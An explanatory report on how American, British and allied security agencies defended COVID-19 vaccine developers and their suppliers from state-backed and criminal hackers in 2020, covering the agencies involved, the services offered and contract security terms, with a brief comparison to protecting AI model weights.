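# How governments defended COVID-19 vaccine developers from hackers in 2020, and what that shows for AI labs

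## Why did governments start defending vaccine research from hackers in 2020?

In 2020 the United States and the United Kingdom, with Canada and other allies, set out to defend the companies and universities developing COVID-19 vaccines against hackers. The hackers included criminals and people working for foreign states. Security agencies briefed the developers on threats, looked for weak points in their networks, helped them after break-ins and, in a few cases, publicly accused the attackers. This was unusual work for the agencies, because the research was mostly stored on private computers and health had never been a high priority for them.

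### Public money, private networks

On 15 May 2020 the White House announced Operation Warp Speed, a programme to develop, make and deliver COVID-19 vaccines and treatments. The Departments of Health and Human Services (HHS) and Defense (DOD) ran it in partnership with private companies. HHS's *Fact Sheet* on the programme gave its goal as 300 million doses of safe and effective vaccine, with the first ready by January 2021. By the end of 2020 the two departments had committed about $13 billion, according to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a review by Congress's auditors. DOD's *Coronavirus* page listed security as one of the programme's five focus areas, alongside vaccines, treatments, tests and the supply chain.

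Private firms did most of the work. The programme backed six vaccines, from Pfizer and its partner BioNTech, Moderna, AstraZeneca, Janssen (part of Johnson & Johnson), Sanofi with GSK, and Novavax. But some firms had outside help. AstraZeneca developed its vaccine with the University of Oxford, and Moderna worked with the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, a federal research institute. To save time, companies began large-scale manufacturing while trials were still running, rather than waiting as usual until they knew the vaccine worked. The government took on much of the financial risk of starting early.

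The US government therefore had a very large stake in computer systems it did not control. Under a deal worth up to $1.95 billion, it would own the first 100 million doses of Pfizer's vaccine, but the research files, trial records and factory systems behind those doses stayed on the computers of Pfizer and its suppliers. The exposure also extended beyond the six companies' head offices. Janssen alone planned to enrol up to 60,000 volunteers at nearly 215 research sites, and outside firms such as Corning and SiO2 made the vials. Writing from inside the defence department's part of the programme, Hall and Packard (2022) count more than 90 sources of supply for the vaccine and treatment makers in *Operation Warp Speed and the Countermeasures Acceleration Group*. They describe the whole biological industry as "primarily nongovernmental" but important to national security.

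### Agencies with little experience of health

The problem fell within the responsibilities of several agencies. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) protects the United States against foreign intelligence services, espionage and cyber operations. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a civilian agency inside the Department of Homeland Security, protects critical infrastructure from physical and cyber threats. It offers companies help and does not regulate them in this role. *People's Republic of China (PRC) Targeting of COVID-19 Research Organizations*, a public notice the two agencies issued on 13 May 2020, sets out this division of labour. The National Security Agency (NSA) collects foreign signals intelligence by intercepting communications abroad and also gives cybersecurity advice.

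In Britain, most of these defensive tasks fall to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), founded in 2016 as the public-facing defensive arm of the intelligence agency GCHQ. Protecting healthcare was its top priority during the pandemic, according to the NCSC's *Annual Review 2020* (2020), and over the summer that came to include the universities and drug companies working on vaccines. The NCSC restated this priority on 30 November, after the press reported that hackers had tried to break into the systems of AstraZeneca and Oxford.

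CyberScoop's *How the government is keeping hackers from disrupting coronavirus vaccine research*, published in September 2020, was the first detailed public account of the American effort. Operation Warp Speed's Security and Assurance team, which handled physical, supply-chain and cyber security, did the work. Its members came from the NSA, the FBI, Homeland Security, HHS and the Defense Digital Service, a Pentagon technology team.

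Much of this work was new to the governments involved. The NSA contributed through its Cybersecurity Directorate, which was less than a year old. Glenn Gerstell, who had been the NSA's general counsel until earlier that year, told CyberScoop that the agency had historically had no one leading on health. He said intelligence officers had concentrated on terrorism, nuclear proliferation and foreign weapons, partly because outbreaks had tended to stay within one country or its neighbours. The health sector also had weaker cyber defences than other industries.

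Gerstell's account needs some qualification, since other parts of the government had worried about medical secrets for years. Bill Evanina, then the top US counterintelligence official, told NPR in spring 2020 that well before the pandemic his staff and their partners were already giving one-day classified briefings to the heads of targeted organisations, including hospitals and drug companies (Michigan Public, *U.S. Officials*). Federal prosecutors had also brought several cases over stolen medical technology. In 2020, agencies went beyond warnings and began offering named companies continuing, hands-on help.

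Companies could guard against some state-backed attacks without an intelligence agency. On 5 May, CISA and the NCSC warned that state-backed groups were password spraying health and research organisations, which means trying commonly used passwords on large numbers of accounts. CISA's *Cyber Warning Issued for Key Healthcare Organizations in UK and USA* (2020) recommended better passwords and a second login check, which any company can manage. Keith Alexander, a former NSA director, argued to CyberScoop that when a nation-state attacks a company, the nation-state wins every time. That seems too strong as a general rule, but it fits better where attackers use tools that nobody has publicly linked to them before, as one Russian group did that year. In such cases a government may know things that the victim has no way of finding out.

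### The attackers

The governments' public accusations centred on Russia and China. In July the NCSC and its Canadian counterpart judged that APT29, a hacking group also known as Cozy Bear, was "almost certainly" part of Russian intelligence. NCSC's *Advisory* (2020) said the group had targeted vaccine developers in Britain, Canada and the United States throughout the year, and the NSA agreed. US prosecutors charged two Chinese men in the same month. U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Hackers Working with the Ministry of State Security Charged* alleged that the pair worked with a Chinese intelligence service while also hacking for their own profit. Prosecutors, quoted in DW's *US charges Chinese hackers with targeting COVID-19 research* (2020), said the men had "probed for vulnerabilities" at companies working on vaccines, tests and treatments. Groups linked to Iran and North Korea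 were also a threat. Reuters reported an Iranian attempt to break into email accounts at the drugmaker Gilead. Iran denied it, and China has long denied corporate espionage. Ordinary criminals were also exploiting the pandemic for money. Tonya Ugoretz, an FBI official, would say only that the bureau had seen reconnaissance and "some intrusions".

### Theft, tampering and delay

Officials feared that hackers might steal the research, alter the trial data, or disrupt the work and delay doses. These harms threaten, respectively, confidentiality, integrity and availability, the three properties that security specialists try to protect in any system.

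The best evidence at the time was for theft. Evanina told a business audience in July that there was "nothing more valuable today than the research for COVID-19 vaccines". He said whichever nation got it would have enormous financial and geopolitical leverage for ten years. Evanina's job was to make executives take the threat seriously, and he offered no figures. His forecast is also most plausible if one country wins the race outright. By 18 December US regulators had authorised two vaccines from separate developers, one of them a partnership with a German company, so a decade of leverage for one country looks doubtful in hindsight.

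Some of those closest to the research doubted that theft mattered much. Anthony Fauci, who directed the federal institute that worked with Moderna, told a House committee in July that anyone who hacked a computer for trial results could read them in a medical journal a few days later. Alexander answered that he would share the results and the vaccine itself, but not the method of making it. Fauci was right that results soon become public, but manufacturing know-how does not, and a rival could use it to save time and money.

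Even so, it is unclear whether theft alone would have caused deaths. The NSA believed that APT29 wanted to speed up Russia's own vaccine, not sabotage anyone else's, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Officials accuse the Kremlin of cyberattacks on COVID-19 vaccine-related targets*. The FBI and CISA wrote in May that theft put the delivery of safe and effective treatments at risk, but did not explain how. Break-ins may have delayed the work, because a company that discovers one has to shut down systems and check what the intruders touched.

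Tampering with trial data would have been worse. Brett Goldstein, who ran the Defense Digital Service, gave CyberScoop the example of a randomised double-blind trial. In such a trial, chance decides who gets the vaccine or a placebo, and neither the volunteers nor the people treating them know who got which. Goldstein asked whether a bad actor could interfere with the data at the drug company, on its way to the government, or after it arrived.

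Tampering with trial data worried people because altering a few records could change a trial's result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trial has two groups of 15,000 volunteers, and that 95 people in the placebo group and 5 in the vaccine group catch COVID-19. Efficacy is one minus the ratio of vaccine cases to placebo cases, 1 − 5/95, or about 95 percent. If an intruder relabels 20 of the placebo cases as vaccine cases, the apparent efficacy falls to 1 − 25/75, or about 67 percent. Changing 20 records out of 30,000 is enough to make an excellent vaccine look mediocre, and changes in the other direction could make a poor one look good. Investigators could probably find the fraud by checking the original records at the trial sites, but that would take weeks.

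Pentagon officials feared that an incident of this kind could force them to scrap months of research, or lead the government to produce a harmful vaccine. They therefore changed how companies applied for authorisation. Companies normally submit their data to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) electronically, but according to Hall and Packard, armed federal agents escorted the files there on encrypted hard drives. Beau Woods of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, said that many people in healthcare took cybersecurity to mean keeping patient records private, whereas he was "much more concerned" about someone altering results. One defence official also worried about the mere perception of interference, since a rumour might put people off a vaccine that nobody had tampered with.

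Bryan Ware, who led CISA's cybersecurity work, told CyberScoop that his agency was seeing espionage, but that attempts to delay production could follow once factories were running. Brigadier General Michael McCurry, the military head of the Operation Warp Speed security team, told Simunaci (2020), in *Operation Warp Speed security team guards virus-fighting effort*, that the team's purpose was to "prevent disruption and maximize the number of doses". He said the culprits could be criminals or lone troublemakers as well as foreign adversaries. Alexander thought states would hold back from physical disruption because it would cause a greater political backlash than meddling with data.

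The vaccine supply chain had little room for delay. One manufacturing site told GAO that it was waiting 4 to 12 weeks for materials that used to be ready to ship within one. By early February 2021, about 449,000 people in the United States had died of COVID-19. In December 2020, IBM researchers found that hackers posing as a biomedical company were sending fraudulent emails to organisations in the cold chain, the refrigerated storage and transport that vaccines need. CISA's *IBM Releases Report on Cyber Actors Targeting the COVID-19 Vaccine Supply Chain* (2020) urged the programme's participants to study the findings. The emails were meant to capture login details, which both spies and saboteurs could use, so they do not show whether Ware's prediction was coming true.

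### March to December 2020

The work of protecting vaccine research began before Operation Warp Speed, the programme it became part of. CyberScoop reports that it began soon after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic on 11 March, two months before the White House announced the programme. That date is based on what officials recalled half a year later, but the public warnings of 8 April, 5 May and 13 May also came before the announcement. In the 5 May warning, Ware said that CISA had already given priority to healthcare organisations and their private suppliers. Government funding for vaccines also began in March.

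| Date in 2020 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| March | The Defense Digital Service and the NSA begin work on protecting vaccine research | CyberScoop |
| 13 March | The United States declares a national emergency | Hall and Packard |
| 30 March | HHS announces $456 million for Johnson & Johnson's vaccine | HHS |
| 8 April | CISA and the NCSC warn about criminals exploiting the pandemic | CISA |
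| 5 May | The same agencies warn of password spraying against health and research bodies | CISA |
| 13 May | The FBI and CISA warn of Chinese attempts to obtain COVID-19 research | FBI and CISA |
| 15 May | The White House announces Operation Warp Speed | DOD |
| 16 July | Britain, Canada and the United States accuse APT29 | NCSC |
| 21 July | US prosecutors announce charges against two Chinese hackers | DW |
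| 27 July | Moderna and Pfizer begin their large final-stage trials | HHS |
| 3 December | CISA passes on IBM's warning about the cold chain | CISA |
| 11 December | The FDA authorises the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine for emergency use | HHS |
| 14 December | The first Americans outside trials receive a vaccine | GAO |

Frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, are in a similar position, though none of these officials made the comparison. Each lab holds model weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained model, and anyone who copies that file can run the model. If foreign states want these files as badly as some wanted vaccine research in 2020, governments will again have to decide how much to help private companies protect them.

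## Which companies did the US government choose to protect, and who ran the effort?

Operation Warp Speed's Security and Assurance team and a separate COVID-19 task force at CISA did most of the work of defending American vaccine makers from hackers. They began with about 30 large companies, which were easy to identify because they were already working with the government on vaccines. The small suppliers that could also delay a vaccine were harder to find, and CISA began looking for them only in the summer of 2020.

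### Two overlapping teams

CISA started by defending hospitals against ransomware, malicious software that locks up a victim's computers until the victim pays. Its director, Chris Krebs, set up Project Taken to do this in March 2020. He used money from the CARES Act, that spring's pandemic relief law, to hire security specialists from outside government, according to The Parallax's *Josh Corman on joining CISA to secure vaccines*, an interview from early 2021. One of them was Josh Corman, the founder of I Am The Cavalry, a volunteer group that works on the safety of medical devices and other connected machines. In *Statement of Joshua Corman* (2022), his testimony to a Senate committee, Corman estimated that 85 percent of hospitals and similar organisations had no experienced security specialist on staff.

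Krebs told a House committee that Project Taken fixed weaknesses in hospitals' systems and sent messages urging attackers to leave hospitals alone. It was not itself a vaccine programme. CISA helped vaccine developers partly through Operation Warp Speed, he said in *Testimony of Christopher C. Krebs* (2021).

The Security and Assurance team answered to General McCurry, one of many military leaders in Operation Warp Speed. About two-thirds of the operation's leaders were military personnel, according to an organisation chart from 30 July 2020 that Becker's Hospital Review reported on in *Military personnel make up lion's share of Operation Warp Speed leaders*. The team had members from the NSA, the FBI and elsewhere. According to Hall and Packard, it also had help from the US Marshals Service, which provided armed escorts for vaccine shipments, and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security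 Agency, whose staff visited companies to advise them on security.

The defence agencies met daily to follow events as they happened, CyberScoop reported. Homeland Security assigned particular CISA staff to some of the best-known companies. The agencies had different legal powers, which could have caused trouble when they all dealt with the same firms, so McCurry had his own lawyer. According to Hall and Packard, the lawyer's job was to attend every meeting with industry and make sure that no agency exceeded its intelligence powers.

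CISA's group grew over the summer. On 22 July, Lyngaas (2020) reported that the agency was bringing in Corman and Rob Arnold, a former executive who had focused on security for small businesses. Beau Woods, who had worked on cybersecurity at the FDA, was due to follow. The group became the CISA COVID Task Force and worked to protect both the hospitals and the vaccine companies. GovCIO Media identifies Steve Luczynski as the task force's lead in *How CISA's COVID-19 Task Force Protected Hospitals and the Vaccine Supply Chain*.

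The two teams' responsibilities overlapped. CISA supplied people to McCurry's team while running its own task force, and Bryan Ware, the agency's cybersecurity chief, was also part of the Security and Assurance operation. McCurry told Simunaci that his team and its partners "research and map out supply chains", and Corman's group did the same from the civilian side.

Insiders disagree about which organisation was better placed to do the job. Hall and Packard, writing from the defence side, say that the Defense Department may be the only body with enough capability and legal authority to protect the country's biological industry. Corman told The Parallax that CISA was the agency "best suited" to these problems, and also the least understood. All three were praising their own employers, but both claims have some merit. The defence agencies had the intelligence and a general to coordinate it,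 while CISA could approach a small civilian company without being its regulator or the police.

Accounts also differ on how smoothly the agencies worked together. Hall and Packard describe a "fast and flat" organisation in which people made decisions on the spot. Corman told senators that working across agencies was "far more challenging" than he had expected, but his example was a ransomware attack on UHS, a hospital chain, in September 2020. It may not be a fair guide to the vaccine work, which, unlike a hospital emergency, had a general in charge of coordinating the response.

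### The 30 large companies

In The Verge's *The COVID-19 vaccines weren't hacked* (July 2021), Woods said Operation Warp Speed was "generally described as being around the 30 biggest companies related to vaccines". The companies' work ranged from research to shipping doses to the states. CISA had to help secure all of them, and Corman said that anyone on the list got priority.

The programme's main partners give a good idea of which companies these were. Besides the six vaccine developers, Hall and Packard name the drugmaker Merck and five distributors: McKesson, AmerisourceBergen, FedEx, UPS and CVS. CyberScoop also mentions the contract manufacturer Emergent BioSolutions and the vial makers Corning and SiO2.

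The vaccine programme, rather than security officials, chose most of these companies. Its vaccine development team had selected the vaccines using four criteria worked out with scientists and the drug industry, and the manufacturers and distributors were included because they were needed to make and deliver the doses. Starting with the programme's main partners was sensible because the developers held the research that foreign spies wanted, but it left out most of those partners' suppliers.

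The agencies also ranked organisations in tiers, including a "Tier 1" list, and a higher tier could bring a company extra help. CISA's *2020 Year in Review* (2020) mentions support for "COVID-19 Tier 0 and Tier 1 providers", so there seems to have been a more select group above Tier 1. It is hard to tell how much of CISA's effort went to these organisations, because the review's count of more than 2,000 assessments, visits, exercises and meetings by regional staff that year includes work on election security.

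### The search for small suppliers

When Corman joined CISA in July, he wrote a problem statement for the agency's part in Operation Warp Speed. He told The Parallax that speed was the point of the mission, since even a one-month delay could affect 3 million people. By the time of the interview, nearly 100,000 Americans were catching the virus each day, or about 3 million a month, and more than 4,000 were dying each day, or over 120,000 a month.

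A month's delay would not have caused all of those deaths, because the first doses went to a small part of the population and protection takes weeks to build up. The figures also come from the worst of the winter. But even a small fraction of 120,000 deaths would be a terrible result of a computer failure at one supplier.

Corman therefore asked colleagues which smaller, less obvious companies could stop a vaccine if something disrupted them. "And no one had an answer," he told The Verge. People elsewhere in the programme probably had some of the answer, since Hall and Packard say that six military logisticians worked at key points in the supply chain to catch shortages early. But tracking shortages would not by itself have shown whether a supplier could survive a cyberattack.

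Corman worked out a method for finding these companies with Reuven Pasternak, a physician and CISA adviser, and Michelle Holko, a fellow on a White House technology scheme. They looked for three things:

- The company's product was in short supply.
- Buyers could not easily replace it with something else.
- Vaccine makers depended on it heavily.

The group also asked foreign partners to name companies that might matter. Corman said that nobody had nominated some of the most important suppliers, but they "bubbled up right to the top" once the group applied these tests. He called the method a "Ball Bearings" analysis. A ball bearing is a cheap part, but a large machine can seize up without it.

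In total, the task force found hundreds of companies that could have put the vaccines at risk. Some had fewer than 100 employees and had never given much thought to hackers. Corman told the Senate committee that most of the small suppliers lacked even basic security. He called such organisations "Target Rich, but Cyber Poor", meaning that attackers had good reason to go after them and they had little means of defence. Woods said that government agencies usually deal with large companies because they have no connections with the small ones.

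A standard formula helps to explain why a little-known supplier might deserve more attention than a famous drugmaker. Krebs gave it in his testimony:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat includes the likelihood of an attack, vulnerability is how easily an attack would succeed, and consequence is how much harm it would do. All three tests in Corman's method are about consequence.

In an invented example with scores from 1 to 5, a famous vaccine developer rates 5 for threat and 2 for vulnerability. It rates 3 for consequence because five other vaccines are in development. Its risk is 5 × 2 × 3 = 30. A small supplier might rate 2 for threat because few attackers have heard of it, 5 for vulnerability because it has no security staff, and 5 for consequence because several developers need its product. Its risk is 2 × 5 × 5 = 50, which is higher than the developer's.

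The ranking depends heavily on the threat score, which is the hardest of the three to judge. If the supplier's threat score falls from 2 to 1, its risk drops to 25 and the developer ranks first again. The espionage that governments described in 2020 targeted organisations with valuable research, which supports a low score for obscure suppliers.

Corman replied that an attacker can hurt a company without targeting it. His example was NotPetya, Russian malicious software that spread far beyond its intended targets in Ukraine in 2017. He told the Senate committee that it caused more than $10 billion of damage worldwide, including $1 billion to Merck. Ransomware gangs also attack whatever they can get into. This is a good argument for protecting small suppliers against disruption, but it gives little reason to think that spies were interested in them.

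### The maker of an mRNA ingredient

Corman's best example was a tiny company, which he did not name, that was one of very few in the world making an ingredient Moderna and Pfizer both needed for their mRNA vaccines. These vaccines carry genetic instructions that the body's cells use to make a harmless piece of the virus. The company employed no cybersecurity specialists, and in the autumn of 2020 Corman was losing sleep over it. "You could sneeze on that one company, and they would be disrupted," he told The Verge.

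He seems to have described the same company to The Parallax a few months earlier, as a very small manufacturer that was critical to nucleic acid vaccines, which include mRNA vaccines. The task force spotted it in the supply chain and contacted it. CISA offered its services, including an early-warning system, and the company accepted right away. Officials later moved it into a higher-risk tier, which gave it access to more help.

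The company met all three of Corman's tests. It also exposed a weakness in the government's wider plan. Operation Warp Speed had backed six vaccines so that the programme could survive one failure, but that protection is weaker if two of the developers rely on the same supplier. Moderna and Pfizer both relied on this company, and their mRNA vaccines were the only ones used in the country's vaccination campaign until regulators authorised Janssen's in late February 2021. Serious trouble at the supplier could have slowed both vaccines at once, however well the two developers protected their own networks.

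Corman said that if hackers had disrupted the company, "we'd be living in a very different world right now". This is hard to check without knowing which company it was. A few other firms also made the ingredient, and the vaccine makers may have had some in stock. The length of any delay would have depended on how quickly the other producers could make more. Krebs told the House committee that CISA dealt with such single points of failure by strengthening the company's defences or finding alternatives to it. A second source of a rare ingredient may have been hard to find during a pandemic, whereas CISA could start helping the existing supplier straight away.

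### From research to distribution

The list of companies kept changing as the vaccines moved from the laboratory to the clinic. It began mainly with organisations doing research and development, followed by companies that made the vaccines in bulk, and then those that stored, shipped and tracked the doses. Corman told The Parallax that a company's likely attackers also depended on the stage it worked at. When he was recruited, he had heard most about hostile states and ransomware, but by the winter he was also worrying about refrigerated trucks.

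In November 2020, ransomware hit cold-storage facilities in the United States. The Moderna and Pfizer vaccines depended on cold storage. The next month, IBM reported a separate campaign of fraudulent emails, and CISA addressed its alert to members of Operation Warp Speed and all organisations that stored or transported vaccines. The task force met every two weeks to plan, and its priorities could change completely between meetings. Corman recalled moving from cold storage to false claims about vaccines, and then to doses wasted because of distribution problems.

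Large companies also joined the list at this stage. Cerner, which sells electronic health records, helped organisations schedule vaccinations and track their stock of doses. It had already signed up for CISA's security alerts when the task force asked it to join other programmes. CISA's staff reviewed its defences and found them strong. Kevin Hutchison, Cerner's cybersecurity operations manager, called the review "a good pat on the back". The review probably reduced risk less than the same hours would have at a company with no security staff, although Cerner's systems reached so many hospitals that a failure there could have been serious.

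Choosing individual companies to protect became much less practical once the doses went out. Hall and Packard count more than 91,000 US delivery sites, and each state had its own procedures. McCurry joined a call with more than 1,500 state and local police agencies to discuss protecting the vaccine in their areas. CISA was writing guidance on cyber and physical threats for organisations whose security ranged from good to very poor. Corman said in I Am The Cavalry's *From The Washington Post Cybersecurity 202* (2021) that CISA had to keep revising its plans as the states changed their procedures.

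## What did US agencies do for the companies, and on what terms?

General McCurry told Simunaci that his team's approach with industry was to "inform, harden, monitor and prepare to respond when necessary". Nearly everything the agencies offered fits one of those four steps, though some kinds of help required much more access to the companies than others. A company could read a warning without telling the government anything about itself, but investigators had to look inside its computers after a break-in.

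Brandon Wales became CISA's acting director in November 2020, after President Trump fired Krebs. His written testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 2 December, *State and Local Cybersecurity Defending our communities from cyber threats amid COVID-19* (Wales, 2020), lists in detail what the agency had done for vaccine companies. The companies were free to refuse this help, but Moderna, at least, also had government contracts with security requirements.

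### Inform

Companies received both classified and unclassified threat briefings, Ware told CyberScoop. Anyone at a company can attend an unclassified briefing and act on it. A classified briefing can include more, such as what a foreign intelligence service wants and how the US government found out. But only people with a security clearance can attend, and they may not repeat the details to colleagues who lack one. An executive might learn that spies are after the company's trial data but be unable to tell the engineers why they have to rebuild a server.

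Agencies can share useful facts with people who lack clearances by leaving out how they learned them and giving only the technical indicators. These are traces of an attack, such as the internet address of the hackers' server, the name of a fake website or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. A company's security staff enter the indicators into their software, which then blocks anything that matches. They can also search old records for the same traces to see whether the hackers have already reached the company's systems. The agency learns nothing about the company unless the company reports what it found.

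Ware said that after each incident Homeland Security shared the indicators with other companies in Operation Warp Speed. Information from an attack on one vaccine developer could then help protect its rivals, which might not have contacted each other. CISA also has an automated system through which the government and private companies can exchange indicators "at machine speed". Indicators go out of date quickly because hackers can rent a new server or alter a file within minutes, so they are most useful in the first few days, or for finding past break-ins.

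Some warnings were specific to one company. Ware said the group had told companies about "a number" of cases in which intelligence or law enforcement agencies were tracking hackers who had targeted them. The NSA was well placed to help because its foreign intelligence can sometimes reveal a planned attack before the hackers reach a company's network. The NSA says in a list of its 2020 achievements that it gave Operation Warp Speed threat intelligence, cybersecurity assessments and basic security guidance.

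CISA also published more general advice, much of it for organisations whose staff had suddenly started working from home. One alert covered VPNs, the encrypted connections these staff used to reach their employer's network.

### Harden

The simplest way for a company to find weak points was to join Cyber Hygiene. The company tells CISA which internet addresses it uses, and CISA's computers repeatedly contact those addresses, identify the software running there and check it against a list of known weaknesses. The company gets an automated report, and its own staff have to install the fixes. The scan covers only what any hacker could reach over the internet, so CISA does not need access to the company's files or internal network.

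Wales described Cyber Hygiene as a standard service, open to all federal agencies and critical infrastructure sectors. The new part was CISA's effort to get the vaccine companies to use it.

Scanning works well for finding a common kind of mistake, such as a forgotten server running old software that hackers already know how to exploit. But it cannot find a flaw that nobody has discovered yet, or stop an employee from opening a malicious attachment. It also does little against password spraying, since hackers who guess the right password can log in to a fully updated system.

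Corman told The Parallax that scanning many organisations at once also let CISA see trends in how quickly they fixed weaknesses and notice when hackers were exploiting flaws in several sectors.

An architecture assessment is much more thorough than a scan. Specialists study how the parts of a company's network connect and what an intruder could do once inside. At a vaccine maker, they might check whether a hacker who got into someone's email could then reach the computers that control production. They need network diagrams, system settings and time with the company's engineers, so the company reveals far more about itself than it would in a scan. It may also end up with a longer and more expensive list of things to fix.

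CISA also planned to assess physical security at companies' sites. It had published advice with the Department of Energy and Britain's NCSC on industrial control systems, the computers that run machinery in factories.

None of this help included money for repairs. Corman said CISA might need new legal powers to buy better security systems for small but important companies. This mattered because a large drugmaker could probably act on a bad scan report within days, but a supplier with no security staff might not even understand it.

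### Monitor

Overwatch was a temporary service that CISA set up with the US intelligence agencies for Operation Warp Speed and related organisations. It looked for signs that hackers were interested in a company, whereas Cyber Hygiene looked for weaknesses in the company's systems. The agencies checked a company's name, website domains and internet addresses against intelligence they were already collecting.

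Suppose an agency is watching a server that foreign hackers use and finds a list of email addresses, some of which belong to a small vaccine supplier. Analysts who usually follow weapons programmes might not recognise the supplier's name or know that it matters. If the supplier has joined Overwatch, the analysts can match its domain to the addresses and make sure it gets a warning.

The company had to provide an accurate list of its domains and addresses, and then act on any warning. As Wales described it, the service did not depend on access to the company's network. Overwatch's warnings depended on intelligence about the hackers, so if no agency was watching a group, the company would get no warning from the service, even during a serious attack. A lack of warnings was therefore weak evidence that a company was safe.

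CISA promised another monitoring service to up to 15 companies. Wales did not explain the technology, but he said several companies were still going through the "adoption and onboarding process", which suggests they had to connect equipment or software. Elsewhere in his testimony, he mentioned sensors on election networks in all 50 states, which detect intrusions partly using intelligence from Homeland Security.

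If the vaccine companies were getting something similar, the sensors would have examined traffic on their networks. That reveals much more than a list of addresses, so it would be understandable if the companies' lawyers and engineers took time to agree. But the first Americans outside trials received a vaccine 12 days after Wales testified, so at least some of the 15 companies were still waiting for this service when most of the development work was over.

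### Prepare to respond

Homeland Security assigned specific CISA staff to some of the best-known companies to help with incidents and other cybersecurity concerns, CyberScoop reported. A company that has just found an intruder can lose hours working out which agency to call and whether its lawyers will let outsiders in. It should be able to move faster if it already knows someone at CISA.

CISA also published materials that companies could use for a tabletop exercise, in which managers talk through an imaginary emergency to test their recovery plans. It sped up more than 70,000 activations of services that give essential callers priority on busy phone networks, including for several hospitals and manufacturers.

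Wales said CISA's help after a break-in included "initial forensics, malware and threat analysis". Forensics usually involves copying records and disks from the affected machines to work out what the intruders did. Malware analysts take the malicious software apart to learn what it can do and which servers it contacts. They can then compare it with the tools of known groups and produce indicators that other companies can use to detect it.

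At this point, a company had to show the government the most. It had to preserve the evidence, even if its staff would rather wipe an infected machine and get back to work, and let outsiders examine systems that might hold valuable research. The word "initial" suggests that CISA began the investigation and left the company, or security firms the company hired, to remove the intruders and rebuild its systems.

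Moderna, which hackers linked to Chinese intelligence had targeted, was one of the few companies to give its own account. It told CyberScoop that it had worked with the FBI when hackers attempted espionage. It also had an internal security team and "external support services", it said, so the government was only part of its defence. CyberScoop contacted more than a dozen other companies in the programme. Many declined to comment, did not reply or would say only that cybersecurity was a priority.

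In some cases, the Defense Department also offered to review suspicious attacks on government officials who worked on Operation Warp Speed.

### CISA's figures for December 2020

Wales gave figures for most of these services. In the table, "most important organisations" is his category, and "prime entities" are the organisations directly responsible for delivering vaccines, rather than their suppliers. An advanced persistent threat is a skilled, well-resourced group of hackers, usually working for a state.

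| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Most important organisations using Cyber Hygiene | Up from 5% to 62% |
| Most important organisations using Overwatch | Up from 0% to 62% |
| Prime entities using each of these services | 100% |
| Notifications about open critical vulnerabilities, advanced persistent threats or break-ins | 6 |
| Advance warnings of state-backed threats | 4 |
| Critical vulnerabilities that CISA notified organisations about | 8 |
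| Alerts about advanced persistent threats targeting the programme | 2 |
| Bulletins of technical indicators | 3 |
| Incident investigations | 6 |
| Companies promised monitoring | Up to 15 |
| Detailed vulnerability and architecture assessments | 17, done or promised |
| Physical security assessments | 10, done or promised |

The four advance warnings covered two "additional" organisations that APT29 was targeting to collect information and two others potentially vulnerable to Chinese activity. The word "additional" implies that the government already knew of other APT29 targets. Some counts may overlap. For example, if CISA notified a company of a break-in and then investigated it, the case would add one to both totals.

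It is unclear whether CISA had carried out the 17 architecture assessments and 10 physical assessments by then. Wales wrote that the agency had "pledged to deliver" monitoring to up to 15 companies and listed the assessments at the end of the same sentence, so grammatically the pledge covers them too. But 17 and 10 are exact numbers, unlike "up to 15", so they could describe finished work rather than a plan.

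The percentages are also a little hard to interpret. Defense Daily took the starting figures of 5 percent and zero to be from the start of the pandemic, and the counts of warnings and investigations to run from May. Wales did not say how many organisations were in the "most important" group. If the group stayed the same size, it must have had at least 21 members, the smallest number that allows both 5 percent (1 in 21) and 62 percent (13 in 21) after rounding. It cannot have had exactly 30, the rough number of large companies Woods mentioned, because no whole number out of 30 rounds to 62 percent.

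### Voluntary help and legal protection

CISA offers services such as Cyber Hygiene for free, and it could not force companies to use them. Wales wrote of companies' "adoption" of the services, and even the small mRNA supplier in Corman's example could have declined them.

Persuading companies took effort. Corman told The Parallax that few people knew CISA existed or what it did, and that fear was also an obstacle. To reassure companies, he stressed that the agency was neither a regulator nor the police. "We're like the fire department," he said. The comparison fits incident response well, but it fits architecture assessments less well because companies may worry about what an assessor will learn about their business.

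A company that shares information about an attack may worry that customers will sue it, a regulator will punish it, or journalists will obtain what it said. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 dealt with some of these concerns. According to CISA, the law made the Department of Homeland Security the federal government's central hub for sharing threat indicators and "defensive measures", which are ways of detecting or blocking an attack.

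Sharing was voluntary, and the act encouraged it mainly by protecting companies from lawsuits. A company that followed the act's rules could not be successfully sued for sharing indicators or defensive measures. It first had to remove personal information that it knew was unrelated to the threat, and it normally had to use Homeland Security's system when sharing with the federal government. The act also exempted the shared information from public records requests and barred agencies from using it to regulate a company's lawful activities. Rivals could exchange indicators without breaking competition law.

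The protection covered only the sharing of information. If hackers stole the medical records of a vaccine trial's volunteers and the company sent CISA the address of the hackers' server, the volunteers could not sue the company for sending the address, but they could still sue it for failing to protect their records. The act applied only to indicators and defensive measures, so it probably did not cover everything investigators might want to see, such as a complete copy of a disk full of research.

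Even this limited protection was not well known. Corman said an organisation could safely share what it knew about a ransomware attack under the 2015 act, but could also be fined for the attack under HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of patients' records, even if it lost no data. He thought confusion over the two laws could lead to preventable harm, and later clarified that more organisations would benefit if they understood the act. HIPAA mainly applies to hospitals, insurers and their contractors, so this was probably a bigger worry for the hospitals that CISA was helping than for most vaccine makers.

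### Binding terms in Moderna's contracts

Contracts gave the government much more power over companies than offers of free help did. HHS has published dozens of partly redacted Operation Warp Speed contracts, for products from vaccines to needles. Two of Moderna's show the kinds of security terms a developer could face.

In August 2020 the Army Contracting Command (2020) agreed to pay Moderna up to $1.525 billion for 100 million doses. The contract had four main security terms:

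- Moderna had to run a security programme to protect the people, information, data and facilities involved. It had 45 days to give the government a written plan.
- It had to write a second plan that identified the critical information, where it was, who was responsible for it and how to protect it.
- It had to provide the details needed for background checks on people with access to critical information about Operation Warp Speed. It also had to accept extra government vetting of key people in "exceptionally sensitive positions".
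- If the programme's security status changed, the government could require Moderna to change its security arrangements.

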